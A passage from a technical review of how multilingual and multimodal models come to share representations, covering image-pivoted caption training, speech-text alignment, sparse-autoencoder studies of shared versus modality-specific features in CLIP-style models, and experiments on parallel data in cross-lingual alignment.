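*Image Pivoting for Learning Multilingual Multimodal Representations* (Gella, Sennrich and colleagues, 2017) described the idea behind this kind of training, which is that moving English captions towards their images and German captions towards theirs may also move captions in the two languages towards each other. The captions don't have to belong to the same photograph. If one photograph of a dog on a beach has an English caption and another has a Spanish one, both captions will end up near the same place if the image encoder gives the photographs similar embeddings.

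The ideal contrastive score makes this argument more precise. Apart from a constant, the score of image $x$ and caption $y$ is the logarithm of $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, so a caption's scores depend only on which images it is likely to accompany. If "a dog on a beach" and its Spanish translation $y'$ accompany the same images equally often, they must have the same score with every image:

$$f(x)\cdot\left(g(y)-g(y')\right)=0 \quad\text{for every image } x$$

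The difference between the embeddings of the English and Spanish captions must be perpendicular to every image embedding. If the image embeddings span the whole space, that difference must be zero, so the two captions have the same embedding.

The loss does not require the representations of an image and its caption to point in the same direction. An ideally trained model could therefore have shared features for English and Spanish but only matched features for images and text. Even in that model, English and Spanish could differ in directions that no image uses, and a real model only approximates the ideal.

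### Why images help less with inference

The same argument implies that training on caption pairs can't separate sentences that fit the same pictures. "A dog waiting for its owner" and "a dog that has lost its owner" could describe nearly the same photographs, so their ideal embeddings under this training are nearly the same. Their Spanish translations are different, so a model trained on translation pairs has to distinguish the sentences to match each one correctly. A classifier needs the same distinction to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other.

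This could explain why images helped much less with inference than with retrieval, but it is an interpretation. Krasner and colleagues note that images and text contain different types of meaning but did not test which kinds of inference suffered.

The English results support the interpretation that the image version's embeddings contain less of what inference requires, rather than being worse aligned across languages. The classifier was trained and tested in English, so alignment between languages was irrelevant, yet the encoder trained on images still scored 12 points lower than the one trained on translations. The average score across all languages was below the English score by about 4 points for the image version and about 5 for the translation version. More exposure to English can't fully explain the gap between the two versions, because the version trained only on English captions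 reached just 53%.

However, both kinds of pair used captions of the same photographs, so the translation pairs did not contain more sentences about abstract subjects. Their advantage may come from small distinctions among captions, or from training the encoder less strongly to ignore distinctions it had already learned. The image version still did better at inference than the original XLM-R, so training on images did not simply erase useful information.

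Other work suggests that each kind of pair can miss some kinds of meaning. *Learning Multilingual Word Embeddings Using Image-Text Data* (2019) suggests that training on images probably produces poorer representations of abstract words such as "democracy" than training on text. *MULE* (2019) found that aligning languages with text alone made image retrieval worse, and attributed this to a loss of visual meaning.

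### Captions written independently

The comparison by Krasner and colleagues is limited mainly because all its captions came from one English set through machine translation. The Japanese captions therefore reflected what English writers chose to mention. Ye and colleagues found that people who caption the same photograph separately in different languages choose different details. If Japanese writers mentioned backgrounds more often than English writers, the Japanese for "a dog" would suggest a plainer photograph than the English does, and the ideal embeddings of the two captions would no longer be identical.

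Gella and colleagues had earlier trained on independent captions, using the English and German descriptions in Multi30K. They trained one model with images as the only link between the languages, and another with an additional loss that brought together the representations of English and German descriptions of the same photograph. They tested image search and the similarity of English sentences, but not whether an English sentence could retrieve its German translation.

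*Lessons learned in multilingual grounded language learning* (Kádár, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) compared independent captions with translations, using 29,000 images with one English and one German text each. After training on English alone, the model ranked a correct English caption among its first ten results for 56.3% of images. Adding German translations raised this to 67.4%, and using independent captions in both languages gave 67.9%. The corresponding German scores were 39.5%, 58.3% and 62.0%. Independent captions were at least as useful as translations for finding texts that fit an image. The test captions were also independently written, which may have favoured the model trained on such captions.

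A year later, *Bootstrapping Disjoint Datasets for Multilingual Multimodal Representation Learning* (Kádár, Alishahi and colleagues, 2019) examined translation retrieval directly. The researchers trained a new text encoder on five English and five German descriptions of each photograph, then tested how well it matched 1,000 English sentences with their German translations.

| Training | English to German | German to English |
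|---|---|---|
| Both languages describe the same images | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Same images, plus a loss that pairs the captions with each other | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Each language describes different images | 73.4% | 70.7% |

Images can therefore align languages even when people write the captions independently, and without an encoder pretrained on huge amounts of text. But every test sentence was a caption or a translation of one, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work for sentences about subjects that are hard to photograph.

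The bottom row contradicts the researchers' 2018 conclusion that giving each language different images made no difference to image retrieval. In that study, they had created the two sets of images by splitting one collection in half. In 2019 they used German captions from Multi30K and English captions from COCO, two collections that are less alike. German captions about dogs could still move close to English ones, but Multi30K has no giraffes, so no German caption would help the encoder place a COCO caption about a giraffe.

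*Low-resource Neural Machine Translation with Cross-modal Alignment* (Yang, Fang and Feng, 2022) used images to help a system translate from languages for which it had no translation pairs. The system learned to translate German into English from paired sentences, but its French and Czech captions were paired only with images. Each language had about 60,000 images of its own, and most of the captions were machine translations. Without the images, the average BLEU score for translating French and Czech into English was 0.21. A contrastive loss on whole captions and images raised it to 8.35, and adding one on individual words and image regions raised it to 15.76.

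Fine-tuning the text-only system on 100 French-English sentence pairs gave an average score of 13.4 for French, compared with 16.5 for the system that had learned French through images alone. Once the text-only system could translate German, 100 translations were almost as useful as 60,000 captioned images. Using both gave 22.9, so the images still helped when some translations were available.

### Training on both kinds of pair

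A model that learns from both images and sentence pairs has to balance two objectives. In *Multilingual Multi-modal Embeddings for Natural Language Processing*, Calixto, Liu and Campbell (2017) varied this balance, using independently written English and German captions. They multiplied the image-sentence loss by $\beta$ and the sentence-sentence loss by $1-\beta$, then added the results.

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25, which made the model train more on sentence pairs, raised its correlation with human ratings of English sentence similarity from 0.752 to 0.797 on one test set. But the model became worse at choosing sentences for an image, and the share of images for which an English description appeared among the first ten results fell from 68.7% to 61.9%.

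*MURAL* (Jain, Guo and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on 1.8 billion image-text pairs and 6 billion translation pairs, and compared it with ALIGN, a similar model trained only on the image-text pairs. On Wikipedia images, adding translations raised the average retrieval score by 8.1 percentage points for eight languages with little data, but by only 1.7 points for nine languages with more. The score for Tajik rose from 21.2% to 35.3%, while English stayed at about 46%.

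More than half of the image captions were in English, so for languages such as Tajik the translations supplied much text that the image data lacked. This alone could explain most of the improvement, so the result doesn't show that the model learns more from a translation pair than from a caption pair because the translation pair is more complete. The two objectives also don't have to share one embedding, because the model passes the output of its single text encoder through one final layer before comparing it with images and a different one before comparing it with translations.

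Developers still choose between these sources of data. *Vision-Grounded Semantic Learning and Alignment for Scalable Multilingual Text-Based Person Retrieval* (2026) describes methods that add translation corpora to English captions, usually linking languages through English text, and methods that machine-translate the captions, often linking languages through images. The machine-translated captions have the same limitation as those of Krasner and colleagues. *uCLIP* (2025) adds new languages by using English as an indirect bridge, without image-text pairs or translation pairs for those languages.

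### Speech and its transcript

Two other kinds of pair could help to separate the effect of crossing modalities from the effect of leaving out content:

| | Most content kept | Much content left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | A sentence and its translation | An article and its summary or headline |
| Different modalities | Speech and its transcript | An image and its caption |

A transcript consistently leaves out the speaker's voice and pace and consistently includes the words, so it is almost completely predictable from the recording. If incomplete content were the only obstacle to shared representations, speech and text should end up with very similar ones.

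*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings, transcripts and translations of the same sentences in 30 languages. In two of the three models studied, the representation of a written sentence was usually less similar to that of its own recording than to that of the closest of its 29 written translations. A typical translation was not necessarily closer than the recording, but the result shows that having the same words is not enough to give speech and text similar representations.

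One likely reason is that a recording enters a model as a much longer sequence than its transcript. The third model, SONAR, reduces both to a single vector of fixed size, and its developers trained it specifically to align languages and modalities. For most languages, SONAR placed a sentence closer to its recording than to any of its translations. Representations of speech and text can therefore become very similar when the training objective rewards similarity. Lee, Liu and colleagues used a measure that ignores any linear transformation between two sets of vectors, so their results can't distinguish shared features from matched ones.

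Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four speech language models the same questions in spoken and written form. In two of the models, the representations of the two forms became similar in the middle layers, but the last layers still favoured the correct answer to different degrees depending on the form. In a third model, the representations were only weakly aligned.

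One of the two well-aligned models, Qwen2.5-Omni, answered 72.7% of a set of written reasoning questions correctly, but only 59.9% of the spoken ones. Most of the difference came from a task that involved working out which people in a chain were telling the truth, where accuracy was 89.6% for text and 52.0% for speech. Misheard words may account for some errors. When the researchers used software to transcribe the questions before passing them to the language model, accuracy on the full set was 67.4%, so the words in the recordings were often enough for a better answer.

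*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found a strong linear correlation between how similar speech and text representations were and how much performance differed. But forcing the representations closer together can hurt performance. When Hsu and colleagues gave the speech vectors at the input layer the same average and spread as the text vectors, accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

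Speech representations may be closer in direction to text representations than image representations are. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) summarises earlier work in which speech and text representations had similar directions but different lengths. This would be compatible with shared features, but a representation's overall direction doesn't show whether each concept has the same direction in both modalities.

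### Texts that leave out content

Paired captions that were written independently, like a text and its summary, are both text but differ in how much detail they contain and what kind. In the 2019 experiment by Kádár and colleagues, adding a loss on such pairs raised translation retrieval from about 83% to 91%. An English and a German caption can therefore help align their languages even when neither translates the other. The model also trained on images, however, so the experiment doesn't show how well the caption pairs would have worked alone.

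In *Grounded and Well-rounded*, Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) came closer to separating the effect of modality from that of missing content. They trained models to write an English caption of a video from one of three inputs: the video, a Chinese caption or another English caption. Each video had ten English captions as targets, so the input caption usually left out something that the target included. For the same reason, most of the Chinese-English pairs can't have been exact translations.

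The comparison used groups of 40 models with matching accuracy, so that differences in quality would not affect the results. Agreement was measured by how often two models predicted the same next word after the same beginning of a caption. Models that used incomplete Chinese captions agreed more with models that used incomplete English captions than with models that used video.

This suggests that modality matters even when the pairs are imperfect in every condition. But the inputs did not omit equal amounts, because a video contains everything its caption writers saw, while a caption contains only what one writer chose to mention. The models also used separate, fixed encoders for video, Chinese and English, and Mickus and colleagues compared the models' predictions without testing whether video and text shared features.

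Some of the difference came directly from the input. When the models' inputs differed, two models with the same kind of input agreed more than two with different kinds in 88% of comparisons. The researchers also trained models on several kinds of input and then gave them all English captions. For these models the figure was 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so training on video had little lasting effect on how they handled text.

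None of these studies used summaries or headlines. A more direct test would be to train one encoder on English articles paired with full German translations and another on the same articles paired with German headlines. If the headline version retrieved translations well but did much worse on inference tasks, as the image version of XLM-R did, missing content could produce that pattern without a difference in modality.

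## Shared and separate features in contrastive image-text models

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features in largely the same image-text models, but have reached different conclusions. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe separate image and text features that work in pairs. Dhimoïla and colleagues find shared features that account for most of the matching between images and text. Lee and colleagues find that the image and text features for one concept point in different directions. The disagreement is partly about the models and partly about the autoencoders.

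### How an autoencoder divides up an embedding

Two equations describe how a sparse autoencoder computes a list of activations $z$ from an embedding $x$ and then rebuilds the embedding as $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \Pi\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The large brackets contain the scores of the $m$ candidate features, and $\Pi$ sets all but the highest ones to zero. The activation $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. The directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary, the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimize the average squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. For the smaller CLIP model, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, Dhimoïla and colleagues used 4,096 directions and let each embedding activate 20.

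This loss does not use modality labels or image-text pairings, so an autoencoder trained on a mixture of image and text embeddings will use one feature for both only if that helps it reconstruct them.

The modality score measures how a feature's activation is divided between images and texts:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}$$

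A feature scores 1 if only images activate it, 0 if only texts do, and 0.5 if both activate it equally. Papadimitriou and colleagues call a feature's average activation its energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues average the squared activation instead, which gives more weight to strong activations.

### Single-modality features that work in pairs

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In every model, the features' modality scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but they were weak, and nearly all the energy was in features active in only one modality.

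An unbalanced training set doesn't explain this. The researchers retrained the autoencoders on seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. The mixture changed how many image and text features the autoencoders found, but the features with the most energy stayed much the same.

A feature's direction separates images from texts if a classifier can tell the two apart by how far their embeddings extend along that direction. When tested, many high-energy features separated them almost perfectly. But many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing, even though only one modality activated them.

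Their explanation is the cut-off in $\Pi$, which can exaggerate small differences between the modalities. Suppose the scores of images and texts for one feature follow two bell curves of equal width, with the image curve centred half a standard deviation higher. Guessing the modality from the score would then be right only 60% of the time. But a sparse feature is active only for unusually high scores. If the cut-off is three standard deviations above the midpoint between the curves, image scores exceed it about five times as often as text scores, and the modality score is about 0.84. With the centres one standard deviation apart, guessing is right 69% of the time, but image scores exceed the cut-off 27 times as often and the modality score is 0.96.

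The autoencoder also computes its scores with $W$, which need not match the directions $d_i$, so a feature's activation can depend on modality even if its direction is neutral. Papadimitriou and colleagues show how a cut-off could split features by modality, but they don't show how much of the split it causes.

To find out how separate features could connect an image to its caption, they gave every pair of features a bridge score:

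$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is large when feature $i$ is active on an image and feature $j$ is active on its caption. The second is the cosine similarity of their directions. The score is high only when both factors are large. Many image and text features had high bridge scores with each other, often in groups. For example, an image feature for surfboards was linked to several text features for related descriptions.

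If we ignore the constant $b$, the dot product of a rebuilt image and its rebuilt caption is the sum of $z_i^{\text{image}} z_j^{\text{text}}(d_i\cdot d_j)$ over all pairs of features. The bridge scores therefore add up to the average similarity of true pairs, and each score is the amount that one pair of features contributes. However, two features that are active on nearly every image and text can have a high bridge score without helping to pick out the right caption.

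### Rewarding the autoencoder for using the same features

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the autoencoder, not the model, causes much of the split. Very different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings equally well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the autoencoder found the features the model uses. They therefore choose between dictionaries using the Iso-Energy Assumption, which is that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in texts.

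They put this into practice by adding a small term to the loss. For an image $x$ and its caption $y$, the loss becomes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\|y-\hat{y}\|^2-\beta\,\frac{z^{\text{image}}\cdot z^{\text{text}}}{\|z^{\text{image}}\|\,\|z^{\text{text}}\|}$$

The last term lowers the loss when an image and its caption activate the same features in the same proportions. This is a stronger condition than the assumption, since a feature could have equal average strength in both modalities without being active on matching inputs. The weight $\beta$ was about 0.0001. Much smaller weights had almost no effect. Weights above 0.001 produced features that were active on every input. Such features make all the activation lists more alike but don't represent anything.

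Their autoencoder also selects features differently, using matching pursuit. It picks the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts the embedding's component along that direction, and repeats the search on what is left.

#### A test with known features

To check that the penalty doesn't produce spurious shared features, they built artificial embeddings from features they chose. Each embedding combined one strong feature that marked its modality with 19 concepts that both members of the pair contained. In one version, each concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities. In the other, the two directions were clearly different, with a cosine only 0.1 above the average similarity between the full embeddings of a true pair. The artificial pairs had about the same similarities as CLIP's embeddings of web images and texts.

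| True directions of a concept | Autoencoder | Distance from the true directions (lower is better) | Agreement with the true activations (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both modalities | Without penalty | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same in both modalities | With penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Different in each modality | Without penalty | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different in each modality | With penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |

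All four autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly. When the concepts were shared, the ordinary autoencoder still divided them into single-modality features. The penalty corrected much of this, but it changed little when the directions were different. This is good evidence that a split dictionary can come from an embedding space with shared features. But an agreement of 0.52 is far from complete recovery, and the test covered only practically identical and clearly different directions, with nothing in between.

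#### Six real models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then compared autoencoders with and without the penalty on two sizes each of CLIP and OpenCLIP, plus SigLIP and SigLIP2. They counted a feature as shared if its modality score was between 0.05 and 0.95. The exact limits made little difference because most scores were close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

Dhimoïla and colleagues divided the total bridge score of pairs with at least one shared feature by the total for pairs of single-modality features. In the smaller CLIP, the penalty raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.23. In the other models, the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 4, reaching between 1.5 (SigLIP2) and 16.6 (the larger OpenCLIP). They conclude that shared features carry the entire signal that connects images and texts. By this measure, that conclusion is too strong, since pairs of single-modality features still account for about 40% of the total in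 SigLIP2.

The strongest single-modality features were near-copies of one another. In CLIP, the strongest text-only features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 and were never active together. Half of the inputs were texts, and these features were collectively active on 46% of inputs, so nearly every text activated exactly one. They work like a constant that marks an embedding as text. This may also account for some of the single-modality energy that Papadimitriou and colleagues found, because an autoencoder with one constant $b$ for both modalities has to use features to represent the difference between the modalities' average embeddings.

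As a causal test, Dhimoïla and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings from the shared features alone. In the smaller CLIP, this reduced the distance between the average image and the average text from 0.72 to 0.04 on web data. They measured retrieval in batches of 256 pairs, as the percentage of cases where the right partner came first:

| Model | Web pairs, all features | Web pairs, shared features only | COCO, all features | COCO, shared features only |
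|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 88.2% | 76.0% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| CLIP, larger | 90.9% | 89.1% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 95.2% | 93.3% | 61.7% | 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 96.4% | 96.4% | 67.8% | 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 63.6% | 58.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7% | 31.3% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Five of the six models lost at most two points on web pairs, which were also the autoencoders' training data. The smaller CLIP lost 12, so some features that the autoencoder assigned to one modality were useful for matching. On COCO, every model lost 3 to 10 points. Rebuilding the embeddings with the autoencoder also lowered performance, from 71% to 53.4% for CLIP on COCO.

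Subtracting each modality's average embedding is much simpler than removing the single-modality features, and it preserves retrieval better. It raised retrieval on web pairs by one point on average, while removing the features lowered it by 2.6 points. But after the subtraction, the image and text embeddings still had different shapes, and only removing the features made them overlap substantially. High retrieval after the gap closes is therefore weak evidence for this particular set of shared features. The overlap is better evidence because it shows that the removed features contained more than a constant offset for each modality.

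The researchers also used the shared features to edit embeddings. To search for a sapphire starting from a picture of a ruby, a program can add the embedding of a text such as "is not red but blue" to the image embedding. The sum then contains features found only in text. When the researchers added only the shared part of the text embedding, retrieval on a fashion dataset hardly changed, rising from 79.4% to 81.2% for SigLIP and by less for CLIP. But the edited embeddings became much more like those of real pictures. A classifier could tell SigLIP2's ordinary sums from real images 99% of the time, and the sums made with only shared features 61% of the time.

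### One concept in two directions

Lee and colleagues question whether a concept has the same direction for images and texts, an assumption behind any dictionary the two share. Their separate autoencoders for images and texts found the two baseball features in CLIP, which had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine distance of 0.42. They found the same pattern in MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. More correlated features tended to be closer in direction, but even above a correlation of 0.8, their cosine distances didn't cluster around zero.

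Some difference is expected, because retraining an autoencoder also changes its directions. But in the retraining test by Papadimitriou and colleagues, the most-used features moved by an average distance of only 0.08. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain a distance of 0.42 for a common feature, though it could for a rare one.

#### Why a common dictionary has to compromise

A single concept illustrates Lee and colleagues' argument. Its image direction $\phi$ and text direction $\psi$ have length one and cosine similarity $\rho$. An autoencoder with two free features can learn both directions and rebuild every embedding perfectly. The image then activates one feature and the text another, so the concept is split.

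If the autoencoder has to use one feature for both, the best choice is the direction halfway between them. Rebuilding either embedding from this direction loses a fraction of its squared length:

$$\text{fraction lost} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For baseball, $\rho$ is 0.58, so the loss is 21%. Only when $\rho$ is exactly 1 does sharing cost nothing.

A penalty can change the outcome by rewarding the common feature. In a simplified version of the loss used by Dhimoïla and colleagues, without the division by the lengths of the activation lists, the common feature becomes the better solution when the weight of the penalty exceeds

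$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For baseball, this threshold is 0.53. For two directions with a cosine of 0.95 it is 0.05, so a weak penalty merges directions that nearly agree and leaves distant ones separate. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, but they normalised the activations first, so their weight can't be compared directly with these thresholds.

#### Matching the features afterwards

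Lee and colleagues therefore recommend separate autoencoders with renumbered text features. Again using lists of activations, they compared this method with several shared dictionaries for CLIP that had the same total number of parameters. One used the penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues, and another used a penalty from *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, which sums $\sqrt{(z_i^{\text{image}})^2+(z_i^{\text{text}})^2}$ over all features. If an image and its caption each activate one feature with strength 1, this penalty is 2 when the features differ and about 1.41 when they are the same.

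| Autoencoder | Squared error on COCO | Right COCO caption first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, no penalty | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One dictionary, penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One dictionary, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two dictionaries, text features renumbered | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The group-sparse penalty improved matching but increased the error, as predicted. The penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues hardly changed the error and did not improve retrieval, so it seems to have had little effect in this test. Lee and colleagues used an autoencoder that keeps the top scores, while Dhimoïla and colleagues had tuned their penalty for matching pursuit.

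Lee and colleagues also tried to add objects to images. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they found the text feature most closely associated with captions that mention the object. They then added the direction of the matching *image* feature to 100 images without the object and checked whether the nearest real images contained it. This worked better than using directions from the common dictionaries, which suggests that the differences in direction matter in practice. However, the features chosen from the common dictionaries may also have matched the objects less well.

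### Does the penalty reveal sharing or impose it?

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* gives a proof that seems to favour shared features. If a split dictionary can rebuild a set of similar pairs, a larger dictionary exists in which every image and its caption have at least one active feature in common. The proof relies on the fact that an image and a caption can only be similar if some image feature and some text feature point in partly the same direction. It rewrites that text feature as a portion of the image feature plus a new perpendicular direction, so the caption now activates the image feature as well.

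But this construction works for any two features with positively related directions, whatever they mean. It could describe part of "policeman" using an image feature for hats. It can also add one new direction for each pair, so a million pairs could add a million directions. The proof shows that a split is avoidable, but it doesn't show that the shared features it constructs correspond to concepts in the model.

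The same rewriting does expose a gap in the choice that Lee and colleagues describe, between splitting a concept and rebuilding it less well. Take the direction $m$ halfway between the two baseball directions, and a direction $r$ perpendicular to it:

$$\phi = 0.89\,m+0.46\,r,\qquad \psi = 0.89\,m-0.46\,r$$

A dictionary can rebuild both embeddings exactly and still have $m$ as a shared feature for baseball if it also contains $r$ as an image-only feature and $-r$ as a text-only feature. Lee and colleagues exclude this solution because their proofs allow only one active feature at a time. Real autoencoders allow more, but using two for one concept leaves fewer for other concepts, so the trade-off remains.

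Matched features at an angle and a shared feature with two single-modality corrections are thus descriptions of the same vectors, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. The correction could, however, be the same for many concepts or different for each. If $r$ were the same for baseball, dogs and policemen, it would mostly encode the modality, and removing it would leave a single direction for each concept. If each concept had its own correction, the differences in direction would be part of how the model represents meaning.

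Dhimoïla and colleagues found near-identical strong features, which supports a common correction. However, Lee and colleagues used autoencoders that each had their own constants, which should already absorb most of a fixed offset, and the directions still differed. Both kinds of correction may therefore be present.

The removal experiment doesn't settle the question either, because both accounts predict good retrieval. The experiment shows that the shared part is enough for most retrieval in the larger models. But two baseball directions with a cosine of 0.58 also have a large part in common, and keeping only that part would make an image and its caption more similar.

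The two groups' simulations seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary shared dictionary worked well when a concept had exactly the same direction in both modalities, but the one Dhimoïla and colleagues tested failed. Dhimoïla and colleagues gave every artificial embedding a strong feature marking its modality, while Lee and colleagues included image-only and text-only concepts but no such marker in every embedding. The marker may lead an ordinary autoencoder to split concepts that are really shared. The groups also used different autoencoder designs, so only a simulation that varies the marker and the design separately could show which one explains the conflict.

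The autoencoder's design also affects results on real data. Dhimoïla and colleagues report results for several ordinary autoencoders trained on the smaller CLIP. One that kept the top 20 scores had a bridge ratio of 1.98 without a penalty, compared with 0.33 for unpenalised matching pursuit. Removing its single-modality features lowered retrieval by only 5 points, compared with 12 points with the penalty, but this autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings less accurately. With a dictionary eight times larger and 50 active features, the design that Papadimitriou and colleagues used reached a ratio of 2.71 without a penalty, and penalised matching pursuit reached 2.69.

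Other autoencoders find much of the sharing without the penalty, so the penalty does not create all of it. The improvement in CLIP is large partly because matching pursuit did so badly without the penalty. Most likely, many concepts have a substantial common component in images and text, and with the penalty the autoencoder sometimes represents that component as one feature even though the image and text directions are not identical.

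Which description is more useful depends on the task. Researchers often name a feature after the word whose text embedding is closest to its direction, and this can fail badly for image features. In the group-sparse study, a classifier for blond hair appeared to rely on features called "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with an ordinary autoencoder. With the penalty, most of the names were similar to "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which also pointed to a known bias in the dataset linking hair colour and gender. For editing an image, the image's own direction may be better.

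### What finished models can't show about captions

None of these researchers trained an image-text model. They took finished models and changed only the autoencoder, so the captions stayed the same. The six models studied by Dhimoïla and colleagues differ in size, data and loss at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the captions. These studies therefore can't show that incomplete captions cause separate features. The same patterns could come from the use of two encoders, the initialization or the loss, all of which also affect the modality gap.

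Some of the single-modality features that Dhimoïla and colleagues found may exist because images and captions omit different things. Some image-only features respond to bad cropping, which captions rarely mention, and some text-only features respond to lists of names or the style of news headlines, which a picture may not show. But other image-only features respond to sports and famous people, which captions often mention, so omission can't fully explain them.

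Lee and colleagues suggest that how often a concept appears in the training pairs could affect how closely its image and text directions align. Training raises the similarity of true pairs, and a concept contributes to that similarity only when it is active, so the directions should move closer together for frequent concepts than for rare ones. They offer this as a possible explanation and don't test it. Training would presumably do little to align the directions of a concept that photographs often show but captions seldom mention. Their equations don't cover that case, because in them an image and its caption always contain the same concepts at the same strengths.

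That assumption also limits their proof that any modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept. Suppose a photograph's embedding represents "dog" and "beach" with equal strength in perpendicular directions, and its caption says only "a dog". The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.71 even if "dog" has the same direction in both, because the caption leaves out the beach.

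Differences in content between images and their captions could also distort the measured directions. Photographs of baseball usually include grass, gloves and a crowd, so an image feature for baseball may combine the game with its setting, while the text feature mainly reflects the words for the game. The angle between the two features would then come partly from this difference.

Researchers could test this by extending the digit experiment by Schrodi and colleagues. They would train three models, one on captions that always name the colour, one on captions that name it half of the time and one on captions that never do, then fit the same autoencoders to all three. If the angle between the image and text features for "yellow" grew as captions named the colour less often, the captions would be responsible. If the angle stayed the same, the more likely cause would be the two encoders or the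 loss. A model with separate encoders for English and German should then show a similar angle, even when it trains on complete translations.

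## How languages come to share features with few or no translations

Most multilingual models use one network for all languages, rather than a separate encoder for each, and learn by predicting words in ordinary text, which is usually in one language at a time. These models come to share features across languages. In the argument from languages to images, this sharing is taken to result from paired meaning, so it matters whether it would also happen without translation pairs.

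### Four models with different amounts of translation

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four language models from scratch, with translation pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens, about four fifths English and one fifth Finnish. The languages differ greatly in grammar, which makes them a hard case.

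Each translation pair appeared in one of 60 formats, such as an instruction to translate an English sentence, followed by the Finnish version. The models only predicted the next token and had no separate loss for matching sentences, so a pair could encourage shared features only because the English words help to predict the Finnish ones.

All four models had 5% of their training text drawn from the translation corpus, so that the text would not also differ in subject matter. The 0% model presumably saw these sentences one at a time, so it may have seen both a sentence and its translation, but not side by side.

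To measure alignment, Leino and Tiedemann ran 20,000 translated news sentences through each finished model. At every layer, they looked for combinations of dimensions in English that rose and fell together with combinations in Finnish. The correlation peaked near 0.7 in all four models, far above its value for an untrained model or for mismatched sentences. But this measure allows a different combination for each language, so separate features that correlate across the two languages would score as well as shared ones.

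They also examined individual neurons, the units whose activity makes up a layer's output. They counted a neuron as language-neutral if its activity gave almost no information about whether a sentence was English or Finnish. In every model, close to 60% of neurons in layers 14 and 15 of 24 were neutral, while the most language-specific neurons were in the first and last few layers. This measure is closer to a test of shared features, but a neutral neuron could still respond to different concepts in the two languages.

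In the hardest test, the researchers changed the language of the model's output. They computed a direction from English to Finnish and added it to the model's internal vectors while it continued an English story. If the model represents content the same way in both languages, it should continue the story in Finnish and still follow the plot. Another language model rated how well each continuation fitted the story, from 1 (unrelated) to 4.

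| | 0% pairs | 1% pairs | 2% pairs | 5% pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-neutral neurons, of 132,096 | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Finnish-specific neurons | 4,666 | 4,485 | 4,538 | 4,531 |
| English-specific neurons | 3,448 | 3,208 | 3,165 | 3,201 |
| Coherence, Finnish story continued in Finnish | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| Coherence, English story steered into Finnish | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

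The steered stories were most coherent in the 5% model, but that model also wrote the most coherent Finnish without steering. Steering lowered its coherence by 0.57 points and the 0% model's by 0.58, so translations made no difference to how well English content carried over.

Translations may have had two smaller effects. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, steering harmed coherence least in the 5% model and most in the 0% model, which suggests that translation pairs speed up early sharing, but the correlations showed no such pattern. The 0% model ended with slightly more language-specific neurons than the 1% and 5% models, which had about the same number. With one training run for each amount, differences this small could be due to chance. The number of language-specific neurons grew in all four models during most of training, so Leino and Tiedemann question whether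 it measures alignment.

The experiment covers one pair of languages, one model size and translation shares of up to 5%. Web text also contains translations that language filters miss, so the 0% model's training data may have included some. If these were already enough to align the languages, adding more would have little effect, which is what the experiment found.

### Models that have read only one language

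Stray translations can help only a model trained on both languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) largely removes this possibility by comparing models each trained on a single language. Its main experiments used nine 125-million-parameter models from the Goldfish family. The models share an architecture but no vocabulary, parameters or training text. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the training text of the non-English models.

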